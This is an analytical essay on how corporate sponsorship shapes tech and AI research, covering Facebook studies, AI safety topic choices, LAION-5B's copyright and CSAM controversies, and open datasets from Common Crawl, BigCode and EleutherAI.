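Counting researchers' ties to companies cannot show whether a company's involvement changed a result. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a possible example of such a change, in which some research involving Meta used looser statistical standards to assess Facebook's benefits than other research used to assess its possible harms.

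Studies of Facebook have used different cutoffs for statistical significance. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect, is below 0.05. *Social network activity and social well-being* (Burke, Marlow and Lento, 2010), which linked Facebook use to benefits, accepted results with p below 0.1. It surveyed about 1,200 Facebook users and came out of a summer spent with the company's data scientists. *Social influence and political mobilization*, a Facebook experiment on voting, used the usual 0.05. It found that messages to 61 million users before the 2010 congressional election directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and another 280,000 indirectly, through their friends.

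The example on the harm side is *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and paid a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the site for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 to stay off for one week. The researchers scored each vote for Donald Trump as 1, each vote for Joe Biden as −1, and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, equivalent to 13 in every 1,000 people switching from Trump to Biden.

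The p-value for this effect was 0.015, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers measured eight main outcomes for Facebook and the same eight for Instagram. If none of the 16 effects were real, that threshold would still produce 0.8 false positives on average. They therefore adjusted for the number of tests and reported a q-value, which estimates the share of findings that would be false if they accepted every result at least this strong. The q-value was 7.6%, above their limit of 5%, so they did not count the effect as significant.

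Bak-Coleman and colleagues are right that the result would have counted under the standards of the earlier studies, because even the adjusted value of 0.076 is below their threshold of 0.1. Whoever sets the threshold can decide whether a result like this one counts as a finding.

The comparison is still not a fair test of whether Meta held harms to a stricter standard. Allcott and colleagues registered their limit in September 2020, before they had the data, and applied it to every outcome, whether or not the result favored Meta. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, from the same project, made a similar adjustment. The lead academics, not Meta, had final authority over the analysis. Allcott and colleagues also reported the result in their abstract, and Gentzkow called the effect "not tiny" at a seminar, according to Nieman Lab (2024).

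The benefit studies are also much older, and social scientists have become stricter about multiple tests since then. Whether the Trump result is a harm depends on the reader's politics, although any sign that Facebook influences votes is awkward for Meta. A better test would take all of Meta's published studies from the same few years, match benefit studies with harm studies that had a similar number of outcomes, and compare their thresholds.

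### From product design to user behaviour

Technology companies can draw attention away from their products by paying for studies of their users, as Coca-Cola did with research on inactivity. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a Facebook study that attributed polarisation more to users than to the algorithm. Google, Facebook and Twitter also funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false stories. Labels may help, but if most funding goes to studying them, fewer people will study whether the design of the feed rewards misinformation.

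Companies' control of data also pushes researchers, even those with no company funding, toward studying users. The tools that platforms once offered outsiders showed what people posted and shared, but much less of what they saw, and gave no direct way to test the recommendation algorithms. In a project with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes research transparency, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about teenage users but barred them from requesting the content those teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had studied content and found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body image problems, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

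The 2026 study looked for signs of this shift by sorting 295 articles into five topics according to the works they cited. Industry ties were unusually common in the group on sharing misinformation, which leaned towards experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in the group on platform dynamics. This fits the theory, but the researchers chose the topic labels themselves, and the platform articles were distinctive for their vocabulary of network structure, which is not quite the same as testing a product's design. In research on mental health, where the companies have a great deal to lose, ties were about as common as in the articles overall. The study also can't show whether company money changed what researchers studied or went to people who already studied users.

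### Topic choice in AI safety research

The closest equivalent for AI safety compares employers rather than funders. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, 1,178 of them on safety and reliability. It compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities.

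The companies' safety work increasingly focused on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and on testing, mostly before release. Universities were much more prominent in work on ethics and bias. Papers on high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

That overall gap is modest, but companies published more than universities on some topics and less on others. Per 1,000 generative AI papers, universities published about 15 on misinformation and companies about 5, with a similar gap for medicine. On hallucinations and other errors, companies published about 16 and universities 8. On persuasion, sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of flattering its user) and related behaviour, each published about 4, and none of those papers covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. Companies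 therefore do study some subjects that could embarrass them. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, which gives companies a commercial reason to study that problem.

This only partly resembles the shift in social media research. Alignment and testing still examine the product, looking for faults in the model itself. Less attention goes to how a company sells and runs the model, such as whether a companion chatbot keeps a lonely teenager talking longer. The companies' reports on misuse are a closer parallel. According to Strauss and colleagues, these reports deal almost entirely with people with bad intentions and leave out the harm that ordinary, profitable use can do.

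Money may not be the main reason for these choices of topic. Strauss and colleagues also blame the belief, which spread through the companies and later some universities, that the greatest danger comes from a model's potential to act autonomously. A nonprofit without any company funding could hold that belief and choose the same topics.

The counts are rough as well. They use keywords in titles and abstracts to find the high-risk topics, and an OpenAI model to pick out and sort the safety papers, even though OpenAI is one of the companies being compared. A Stanford paper funded by Google counts as university work, and nonprofit groups have no category of their own.

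### Comparing safety findings by funder

No published study appears to compare the safety findings of nonprofit AI groups according to who funds them. Researchers could start with the papers collected in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which include work from EleutherAI, METR and Redwood Research as well as Anthropic, Google and Meta. They would need to record what each company gave each group each year, including computing, model access and seconded staff, but much of this information is not public. They would also need a list of abandoned evaluations, which AI research lacks.

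Next, raters who did not know who funded each study would have to judge whether each finding helped or hurt each company. The most convincing evidence would come from several groups with different funders testing the same version of a model for the same danger, much as Oostrom compared trials of the same pair of drugs.

Such a study would need about 200 sponsored evaluations and 200 others to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the worked example for drug trials, with 64% of sponsored evaluations and 50% of the others favouring the sponsor. Nonprofit groups have probably not published that many comparable evaluations.

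A comparison group may be even harder to find. Even METR depends on companies for model access, so it can't count as a group with no ties. Coefficient Giving supports so much of the field that researchers would struggle to separate the effect of its money from the habits of the groups it chooses. It would be easiest to begin with open-weight models.

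## Training data collected by nonprofits and used by their sponsors

When a nonprofit publishes a training dataset, its sponsors can use it like anyone else, and some build products with it. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.85 billion captioned images that the German association LAION released in March 2022. Stability AI, a London start-up, gave LAION computing power for the work and then sold access to Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on parts of the dataset. The list turned out to include links to child abuse images. A photographer's lawsuit against LAION has also reached Germany's highest civil court.

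### From web pages to Stable Diffusion

The images came from other people's websites. Common Crawl, an American nonprofit, has copied public web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot of around 3 billion pages about once a month. From September 2021 to January 2022, LAION's volunteers ran software over these snapshots to find images with alt-text, the short description that a website attaches to an image for people who cannot see it. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software downloaded each image and tested whether it matched its description.

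The test relied on CLIP, a model that OpenAI had released for free. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, so that an image and an accurate caption get similar lists. LAION scored each pair by how similar its two lists were, with identical lists scoring 1, and kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored at least 0.26. This removed about 90% of the 50 billion candidates. LAION published the web addresses and captions of the rest but not the images, so anyone training on the dataset had to download the images from the original sites.

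People looked only at samples. At one image a second, day and night, checking the whole dataset would take one person 185 years.

LAION paid nobody for this work, and sponsors supplied much of the computing. In the launch announcement, *LAION-5B*, Beaumont (2022) thanked Stability AI, a firm called Doodlebot, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The later paper names only Hugging Face and Stability AI as sponsors and acknowledges "continuous financial support" from both. Neither document gives an amount.

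The computing probably didn't cost much. At the speeds given in the paper, comparing 50 billion images with their captions would take about 7,700 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip. A second pass over the 5.85 billion that remained, with a larger version of CLIP, would take about 5,200 hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, the two steps would cost roughly $26,000. This estimate excludes storage, failed runs and the 300 or so small servers that downloaded the images.

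Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed the first versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Stability AI provided the computing power. The developers estimated that training took about 150,000 hours on A100 chips, more than ten times the estimate for collecting the data. They used three parts of LAION-5B: the English image-text pairs, the high-resolution images, and images that software had rated as attractive. Stability AI then sold access to the model through a website called DreamStudio.

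Schuhmann and colleagues at LAION warned that "under no circumstance" should anyone put models trained on the raw LAION-5B dataset into production, and called that use neither safe nor responsible. But their paper also lists Stable Diffusion among the successes that show the dataset's usefulness. LAION's licence for the links and captions allows commercial use, so the warning had no legal force. Developers largely ignored it, according to Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way*, which names Midjourney as another commercial image generator trained partly on LAION-5B.

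### The charge of data laundering

In September 2022, the technology writer Andy Baio named this arrangement in *AI Data Laundering* (Baio, 2022). He began with Make-A-Video, a video generator that Meta had announced the day before. Meta had trained it on 10.7 million watermarked clips scraped from the stock agency Shutterstock and 10 million clips from a dataset that Microsoft researchers had built from YouTube videos.

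In Baio's account, a company gives money or computing power to a university or nonprofit, which collects the data and sometimes trains the model too. If the owners of the pictures complain, the research group can defend itself as a non-commercial researcher. The company sells a product built on the results and can refer questions about the data to the researchers. Baio's main example was Stability AI, which had supported both LAION and the Munich group. Baio called this laundering because it turns other people's pictures into an openly licensed dataset or model.

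The charge is partly a legal prediction and partly a claim about responsibility, and the prediction hasn't held up well. Artists in California sued Stability AI in January 2023, and Getty Images soon did the same in London and the United States. None of them sued LAION. Any protection LAION has as a research group covers only its own copying. Because the dataset contains only links, whoever trained Stable Diffusion had to copy the images again and needs a separate legal justification for that. The location of the training helped Stability AI more in the London case, where Getty dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain.

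Christoph Schuhmann, the teacher who started LAION, gave a different reason for building the dataset. He told the Associated Press that a public dataset would help keep AI out of the hands of a few powerful companies, which he called "much safer and much more fair" (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*). Larger companies had already scraped the web for their own training data. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million private image-text pairs, and Google trained a similar model on 6.6 billion.

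Artists could search LAION's list of links for their own work, and in 2022 two of them, Holly Herndon and Mat Dryden, were already developing tools to help others opt out of training. This openness is a good reason to doubt that Stability AI funded LAION to hide where its data came from, since a private scrape would have hidden it far better. It doesn't settle whether the artists should have had a say before LAION collected the links.

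*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that open AI systems should face the same legal and ethical standards as closed ones, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. Under such a rule, LAION might qualify for the safe harbour, but a company that sold a model trained on LAION's data would not.

### Child abuse images in the dataset

On 20 December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied abuse of online services, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). For this report, David Thiel, the group's chief technologist, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in several ways, mainly with Microsoft's PhotoDNA. PhotoDNA reduces an image to a digital fingerprint, called a hash, that stays much the same when someone resizes the picture. Child protection organisations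 keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so Thiel could look for matches.

Thiel also used cryptographic hashes, which match only if two files are identical. To find images not yet on any list, Thiel searched for pictures with CLIP embeddings close to those of known abuse images and ran software to classify explicit material. The researchers did not view the images. They reported matches to the American clearing house for such reports, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

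The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them (404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*). Thiel had checked about 32 million entries, roughly half a percent of the dataset, and called the validated number a significant undercount (The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023). The entries were not a random sample, so multiplying the count by 200 would not give a valid estimate for the whole dataset.

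LAION withdrew its datasets the day before the report came out. LAION (2023) defended its "rigorous filters" and said it was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse images. 404 Media found public chats from 2021 in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility that their scrapes would pick up such material.

LAION later complained that it had learned of the report from Bloomberg only one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the images for weeks or months. An earlier warning would have let LAION close the dataset sooner. Stanford had been reporting the image addresses to child protection organisations, which, unlike LAION, can get the pictures themselves taken down. But there was no obvious benefit in telling the press before LAION.

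The withdrawal did not affect copies that others had already downloaded, or the models trained on them. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version without the later safeguards, was still on Hugging Face months afterwards. Runway took it down around the time LAION released its cleaned dataset, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

### The cleaned version

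LAION published the replacement, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. The British and Canadian organisations supplied about 16 million hashes, and Thiel supplied another 3,114 (LAION, 2024). LAION had already computed hashes of the images in its dataset in early 2023, for a study of how attackers might slip false images into training data. Comparing the lists let it remove suspect links without opening them. The three sources produced 2,861 matches, or 2,236 after removing duplicates. LAION also deleted 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they led to private photographs of children.

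LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners, and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands. It is an upper bound in one sense, since many of the links were probably dead by then. But the true number could be higher. The hashes LAION used match only identical files, so the comparison would have missed any known image that a website had resized or recompressed. It also could not find abuse images that no organisation had yet recorded.

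LAION's own software had already scored each entry in the original dataset for how likely the image was to be explicit, and the great majority of the matches scored above 0.99. LAION labelled explicit images but left them in, so that researchers could study them and each user could decide what to exclude. The stricter of the two new versions removes everything that scores above 0.45, which is only 3% of the dataset. If LAION had applied that threshold in 2022, it would have removed most of the abuse images it later found, without having to recognise them as abuse.

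LAION asks people who want access to Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. The dataset's Apache 2.0 licence still permits commercial use.

### Who answered for the data

The Stanford report tested the other half of Baio's charge, that none of the organisations ends up responsible. O'Brien and Hadero asked several of them to respond.

| Organisation | Its part | Its position when the report came out |
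|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Copied the web pages | LAION should have scanned and filtered what it took |
| LAION | Chose and published the links | Withdrew the datasets and defended its filters |
| Stability AI | Sponsored the dataset, paid for training, sold the product | Hosted only filtered versions and had not released the older model |
| Hugging Face | Sponsored the dataset, hosted data and models | Already worked with regulators and child safety groups |

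Each position is defensible on its own. Common Crawl does not choose images for training, LAION warned against commercial use, and Runway, not Stability AI, had released version 1.5. But LAION, which had no paid staff on the project, was the only one of the four to take its data offline immediately. Tech Policy Press' *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion and the Original Sin of Generative AI* calls the result ongoing negligence in the supply of AI training data. On responsibility, Baio's description fits what happened fairly well, although nothing suggests that the companies planned it.

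Google also used a LAION dataset to build its image generator, Imagen. An audit of the dataset found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and Google decided in 2022 not to release the model to the public. A company could therefore examine the data that volunteers had collected and act on what it found.

### Sponsorship, volunteers and scraping

There is no public evidence that a sponsor asked LAION to filter less. LAION had used the same method for LAION-400M, a smaller dataset released in August 2021. Researchers led by Abeba Birhane soon found pornography and misogynistic and racist material in it, and LAION responded by improving its labels for LAION-5B. LAION chose to label such material instead of deleting it because it wanted the dataset to be used for research on uncurated data.

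Volunteer staffing probably mattered more. LAION tried to filter out illegal material, but the Stanford report concluded that it might have done better had it consulted child safety experts earlier. Once LAION had the hash lists, it did the matching between February and April 2024. The delay in 2022 therefore had less to do with money than with nobody being responsible for contacting a child protection organisation before the release.

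The University of Washington told LAION that its project did not need approval as research on human subjects, because the data was public and the researchers did not interact with the people in the pictures. The ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, the conference that published the project's paper, found no serious issues.

Sponsorship contributed to the harm in less direct ways. The sponsors' computing helped LAION build a dataset 14 times as large as the previous one, which would contain 14 times as many illegal links if their share stayed the same. The sponsors could have made hash matching a condition of their support, but nothing public suggests that any did. Stability AI's largest contribution came after the release, when it paid to use a dataset labelled for research to train a model that anyone could download. Thiel blamed the competitive rush to market for many of these problems.

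Thiel could investigate because LAION had published its list. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can run the same search on the private datasets behind their early image models, so the absence of a similar scandal is not evidence that their data was cleaner. But publishing the list also spread the harm, since thousands of people could download the images and nobody has a full list of who did. Thiel thought a scrape of the whole web should have stayed within a research operation, or at least received much closer attention before release. A compromise would be to let outside auditors search the full dataset before publication and give everyone else the cleaned version.

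### When a sponsor's influence removes legal protection

European copyright law has a test for sponsor influence in its research exception, which lets research organisations copy works for automated analysis without asking permission. The EU created the exception in Article 3 of its 2019 copyright directive, and Germany adopted it as Section 60d of its Copyright Act. It covers universities, research institutes and other bodies that do scientific research if they pursue non-commercial purposes, reinvest all their profits in research or serve a public-interest mission that the state recognises.

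A research organisation loses this exception if a private company has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. Suppose a company pays for all of a laboratory's computing and picks its projects, but the laboratory publishes each dataset to everybody on the same day. The laboratory keeps the exception because the company gets nothing early. It would lose the exception if the company received each dataset three months before the public. A company that made one small grant in return for the same early access would not endanger the exception, because it would have no decisive influence.

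The directive's introductory text gives a company that controls an organisation as a shareholder or member as an example of decisive influence. It's less clear whether a company can have decisive influence over a group only because the group depends on the company's computing. If courts require formal control, the test will not cover this kind of dependence, which is the most common kind among nonprofit AI research groups.

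The exception is valuable mainly because copyright owners cannot opt out of it. Article 4 of the directive contains a second exception that anyone can use, including companies, but owners can opt out of that one by reserving the right to automated analysis. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. A company that wanted to use a nonprofit to get around copyright in Europe would therefore gain most on works whose owners had opted out. It would still need its own legal basis for any copies it made later.

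### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, sued LAION in Hamburg after finding one of his pictures in the dataset. LAION had downloaded the picture from a photo agency's website to check whether it matched its description. The agency's terms of use barred automated programs from the site.

The regional court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It relied solely on the research exception, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. Kneschke had argued that Stability AI had decisive influence over LAION. In its judgment, the court found that he had not shown that the company had preferential access to the results. It also held that the paid work some LAION members did for AI companies did not make LAION's research commercial.

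The higher regional court upheld the dismissal on 10 December 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the judges treated creating and publishing the dataset as scientific research because it was a systematic and verifiable process aimed at gaining knowledge. They considered it irrelevant that companies could also use the data, since an open dataset is available to everyone.

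Under this reasoning, any group that publishes its work can easily pass the influence test. If everyone gets the data at the same time, no sponsor has preferential access in the legal sense, however much it paid. But a public dataset is more useful to those with the computing power to train on it. LAION used a publicly funded German supercomputer to train one of its own CLIP models on the smaller LAION-400M, which took 400 A100 chips 88 hours. Few of the people who could download LAION-5B had comparable computing power, but its sponsor Stability AI did, so it could benefit more than almost anyone else without a private copy.

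A stricter rule that removed a research group's exception whenever a sponsor found its data useful would give the group a reason to refuse company money, but the group might also publish less. The present rule at least rewards groups for releasing their data to everyone.

The appeal court's second reason for its decision was that LAION could also use the general exception, because the agency had written its ban in ordinary language that software could not reliably interpret in 2021. The ban also did not mention text and data mining, the legal term for automated analysis. If software can now interpret such language, a court might decide differently about pictures collected today.

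Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice in December 2025 (Preiss, *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals to top German*, 2025). The court heard the case on 3 September 2026 (Deutschlandfunk, *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training*, 2026) and plans to announce its decision on 17 December (Zeitgeistish, *Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026). LAION needs only one of the two exceptions to win, so if the judges accept the general one, they may never rule on how much influence a sponsor can have.

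A case before the EU's Court of Justice could make the research exception less important. A Hungarian publisher sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. Szpunar considered the questions about training inadmissible but answered them anyway. In Szpunar's view, the general exception usually covers AI training if the developer has lawful access to the works and avoids obvious pirate sites (KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026)). The opinion does not bind the court, but the judges often follow such advice. If they follow it here, companies will have less reason to rely on a nonprofit, except for works whose owners have validly opted out.

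The United States has no equivalent test. American courts decide case by case whether copying is fair use, weighing four factors, including whether the use is commercial or for nonprofit education. A nonprofit may find it easier to defend its copying, as Baio argued, but the statute doesn't mention who funds it. Commercial companies can also qualify, as Google did in 2015 when a federal appeals court accepted its scanning of millions of books as fair use. A court can also judge the nonprofit's copying separately from the sponsor's and reach different conclusions.

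### Common Crawl's donors

Common Crawl had collected web pages for years before AI companies began giving it money. For about 15 years nearly all its funding came from the family foundation of its founder, the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave it $250,000, as Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2025.

Companies have long relied on Common Crawl's archive. Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation examined 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 and found that almost two thirds used a filtered version of its data. He also found that Common Crawl deliberately leaves in hateful and offensive pages, partly so that researchers can study them, and expects whoever uses the data to filter it. LAION took the same approach to explicit images and expected model developers to filter them. When each group relies on the next to filter, unfiltered material can still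 reach a product, even if every group has a reasonable research purpose.

Reisner's main accusation was that Common Crawl had archived many paywalled news articles and misled publishers who asked it to remove their work. Many sites send the full text of an article to the browser before a script hides it from nonsubscribers, so a crawler that does not run the script gets the whole article. Common Crawl denied misleading anyone and said that its crawler collects only publicly accessible pages, does not log in to websites and does not try to get around access restrictions.

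The two descriptions of the crawling are compatible, because Common Crawl could have copied articles that publishers meant to sell without breaking into anything. The donations cannot explain why Common Crawl started collecting these pages, because it did so long before 2023. They could make it more reluctant to delete articles that its new donors find valuable, but there is no public evidence that they have. Common Crawl also has its own reasons to resist deletion, because it sees itself as an archive and other researchers need the old snapshots to stay the same.

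### BigCode's opt-out scheme

BigCode gave more control to the people whose work it collected. Hugging Face and the business software company ServiceNow started the project in 2022 to build AI models that write code. It is an open research collaboration led by the two companies, so it isn't a nonprofit in the same sense as LAION, and the sponsors made many of the decisions themselves.

The first version of BigCode's dataset, The Stack, contained only code under permissive licences, which let others reuse it with few conditions. BigCode also built a search page where programmers could enter their username, see whether the dataset included their work and ask for its removal. Later versions left out the code of programmers who asked. Anyone who downloads The Stack has to agree to switch to the newest version, so that they also stop using the removed code.

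Programmers can opt out only if they know about the dataset, and BigCode cannot remove their code from a model that someone has already trained. BigCode also weakened its licence rule in 2024, when the second version of The Stack added code with no licence, for which the owner has given no general permission.

ServiceNow adapted BigCode's StarCoder model for its own product, much as Stability AI did with LAION's data. But the companies that led BigCode also had their names on the dataset and ran the removal process, so programmers knew where to send complaints.

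### From the Pile to the Common Pile

EleutherAI replaced the Pile, a dataset of uncertain legality, with one built from material that anyone may reuse. Its volunteers had released the Pile, 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, at the end of 2020. One source was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. Companies that had not paid for the Pile used it too, including Meta, which trained its first Llama model partly on Books3. In 2023 the website that hosted Books3 removed it after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group.

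EleutherAI became a formal nonprofit the same year, with donations from Stability AI, Hugging Face, the design company Canva and others. In June 2025 it and its partners, including Hugging Face, Ai2 and the University of Toronto, published the Common Pile, a dataset of 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources. All of the text is in the public domain or under licences that allow anyone to use, change and share it. The team left out sources if it could not be confident about their licences. It was particularly wary of "license laundering", in which someone uploads another person's work under an open licence without permission.

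To test the data, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models. They performed about as well as Meta's first and second Llama models of the same size, which used a similar amount of computing but were already old by 2025. This shows that a group can train a useful small model without pirated books. The largest models need far more text, and this result doesn't establish that openly licensed text would be enough for them.

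When the Common Pile came out, Biderman wrote that lawsuits over AI training had not much changed where companies got their data, but had made them far less willing to disclose it. A company that keeps its sources secret gives copyright owners less to sue over. Groups like EleutherAI and LAION publish their sources, so they are easier to sue, even though they have much less money.

Hugging Face sponsored LAION's largely unfiltered scrape, co-led BigCode's opt-out scheme and helped build the openly licensed Common Pile. Its support therefore cannot explain why the three projects treated copyright owners so differently. The people in charge had different aims, and the legal risks had grown by 2025. Open text and code are also easier to find than billions of openly licensed, captioned photographs.

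## How sponsors affect what is released, and what happens when they leave

A sponsor can influence a study even after the research is finished, by affecting when or whether the results are published. In university science, company funding is associated with delays and secrecy. Nonprofit AI groups may face the opposite pressure, because some of their main sponsors earn more when anyone can download a model for free.

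### Delay and secrecy in university research

In 1996 Blumenthal, Campbell and Causino published a survey of 2,052 life scientists at the 50 American universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health. Companies supported the research of 28% of them. Of the scientists with company funding, 14.5% said that their work had produced trade secrets, compared with 4.7% of those without it. The company-funded scientists were also more likely to have considered commercial prospects when choosing a topic (35% against 14%). Some of this difference probably existed before the companies funded them, because companies look for scientists whose work has commercial uses.

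The following year, Blumenthal's team published figures on publication delays, which *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* (Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues, 2014) later summarised. A fifth of the scientists had delayed a publication by more than six months, and 28% of those, or 5.6% of everyone surveyed, had done so to slow the spread of unwanted results. The 5.6% includes both scientists whose sponsors held up a paper and scientists who censored themselves. In one well-known case, the drug company Boots tried to stop researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, from publishing evidence that its thyroid drug Synthroid worked no better than generic versions.

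In a 2006 follow-up survey, scientists with company funding still reported this kind of delay more often than the others (5% against 1%). If a quarter of the scientists had company funding, the overall rate would be 2%, so such delays had probably become rarer.

Rates of patenting and trade secrecy also more than doubled after 1985 among scientists who took no company money, Medical Xpress (2009) reported. In another survey, of more than 1,800 life scientists, 44% of the geneticists and 32% of the rest had withheld data in some way, according to ScienceBlog. Many of them did so to protect a lead over other scientists, a motive unrelated to sponsorship.

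The gap looks larger in Germany. Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole (2011), in *Delay and Secrecy*, asked researchers whether outside funding had led to a delay, a partial ban or a complete ban on publishing. Of those with company sponsors, 41% reported a partial or complete ban, compared with 7% of those with other outside funders. A 10% increase in the company share of a researcher's outside budget was associated with a 4.4 percentage point higher chance of any restriction, from an average of about 25%. The link remained when Czarnitzki and colleagues allowed for the possibility that researchers who care less about publishing accept company money more readily.

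Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Publication records avoid that problem, and they also show a gap. *Public availability of results of observational studies evaluating an intervention* followed 489 registered studies. Within two years of finishing, 13.2% of the company-funded studies had published results, compared with 38.7% of the others. *Responsible Translation of Stem Cell Research* found that six months after a trial ended, trials without company sponsors were being published at four times the rate of company-sponsored ones, but the rates were equal by 22 months. Company sponsorship in stem cell research seems to have meant late publication more than non-publication.

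Restrictions are most likely when the sponsor has a particular product in mind. Kneller and colleagues drew on interviews with 90 companies in four countries and found that disputes over publication were common in narrowly focused projects but rare in exploratory ones. If this pattern holds for AI groups, they should expect more disputes over releasing a dataset that a company commissioned than over releasing work funded by a general grant.

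### Why some AI sponsors gain from openness

Many sponsors of AI research sell what people need to use the models it produces, rather than models of their own. A free model still has to run on chips, usually in a rented data centre, so chip makers and cloud providers can gain from a model they don't own. Companies that host models, such as Hugging Face, gain because they have more to offer paying customers.

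The chip maker Nvidia also has a financial interest in supporting open models, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Open-source AI without Jensen*. If a handful of AI companies buy most of its chips, they can afford to design their own and buy less from Nvidia. Open models let many smaller companies run AI for themselves, which spreads Nvidia's sales over more customers. Nathan Lambert has worked on Ai2's models, so he has experience of receiving this kind of sponsorship.

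Other companies sell access to their own private models and may lose customers to a good free one. Google could gain or lose from openness, since it sells access to Gemini and also rents out chips on which people run open models. Biderman told US senators that "all incentives point towards making less open systems", referring to the companies that develop models. She pointed out that even those that release a finished model often hide how they trained it.

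A chip maker gains from open weights whether or not the training data is public. Commercial sponsors may therefore support releasing only the weights, although answering many safety questions also requires the data. The chip maker's gains may also come slowly. Lambert notes that chips are so scarce that companies offering open models have little reason to compete on price, which keeps those models from becoming the cheap commodity their supporters hope for.

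An interest in openness matters most during the safety review before a release, when a group tests what a model could help people do and decides whether to publish it, change it or hold it back. In medicine, the main worry about sponsors is that the public learns of a result too late. A group with an open-weight model also has to worry about releasing it too early, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

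Suppose a cloud provider plans to launch a service built on a nonprofit's new model on 1 March, and in February the nonprofit's testers find a problem that would take two months to fix. Even if the provider never hears about the problem, the testers may feel pressure to approve the release because they know the launch date and know that the provider supplies their computers. The group would find it easier to resist that pressure if it had decided before training began which test results would stop a release.

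Early release can also help safety, since outsiders find faults that a small team missed. A sponsor's interest in openness does harm only if the review is shortened or overruled because of it. The best-documented case of a sponsor benefiting from the timing of a nonprofit's release involves EleutherAI, and it is much milder than a shortened or overruled review.

### EleutherAI's sponsors and releases

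EleutherAI's founders set out in 2020 to make a public equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's private language model. This took far more computing than volunteers could supply, so the group needed somebody with a data centre. In an old FAQ, EleutherAI rejected the idea of pooling people's own chips over the internet because the methods were slow and open to sabotage, and too few people were likely to join. In their paper *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) thanked CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, which both rent out AI chips, along with Google's TPU programme, Stability AI and the investor Nat Friedman.

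In February 2022 EleutherAI finished GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest public language model in English, which it had trained on CoreWeave's chips. CoreWeave (2022) announced that businesses could use the model that day, before its full release, through GooseAI, a service that ran on CoreWeave's cloud.

This is a documented advantage for a sponsor. There is no evidence that CoreWeave asked for it or that it affected EleutherAI's decision to publish the model. Publishing the model had been the project's purpose from the start. It is unknown whether the arrangement shortened any safety checks.

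Sponsors did not set EleutherAI's projects in those years, at least not formally. Members started projects that interested them, then found volunteers and asked for a share of the group's computing, according to Phang and colleagues. Almost all of the discussion took place on a public chat server, where both sponsors and their competitors could follow the work as it happened. In the life sciences, companies that sponsor university research commonly demand 30 to 90 days to review results before anyone submits them for publication, according to *Managing the Triple Helix in the Life Sciences*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

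Working in public made it harder for the group to check its conversations for dangerous information. Phang and colleagues wrote that the group thought carefully before releasing a major model but could not review every conversation in the same way. It relied on its members to be responsible.

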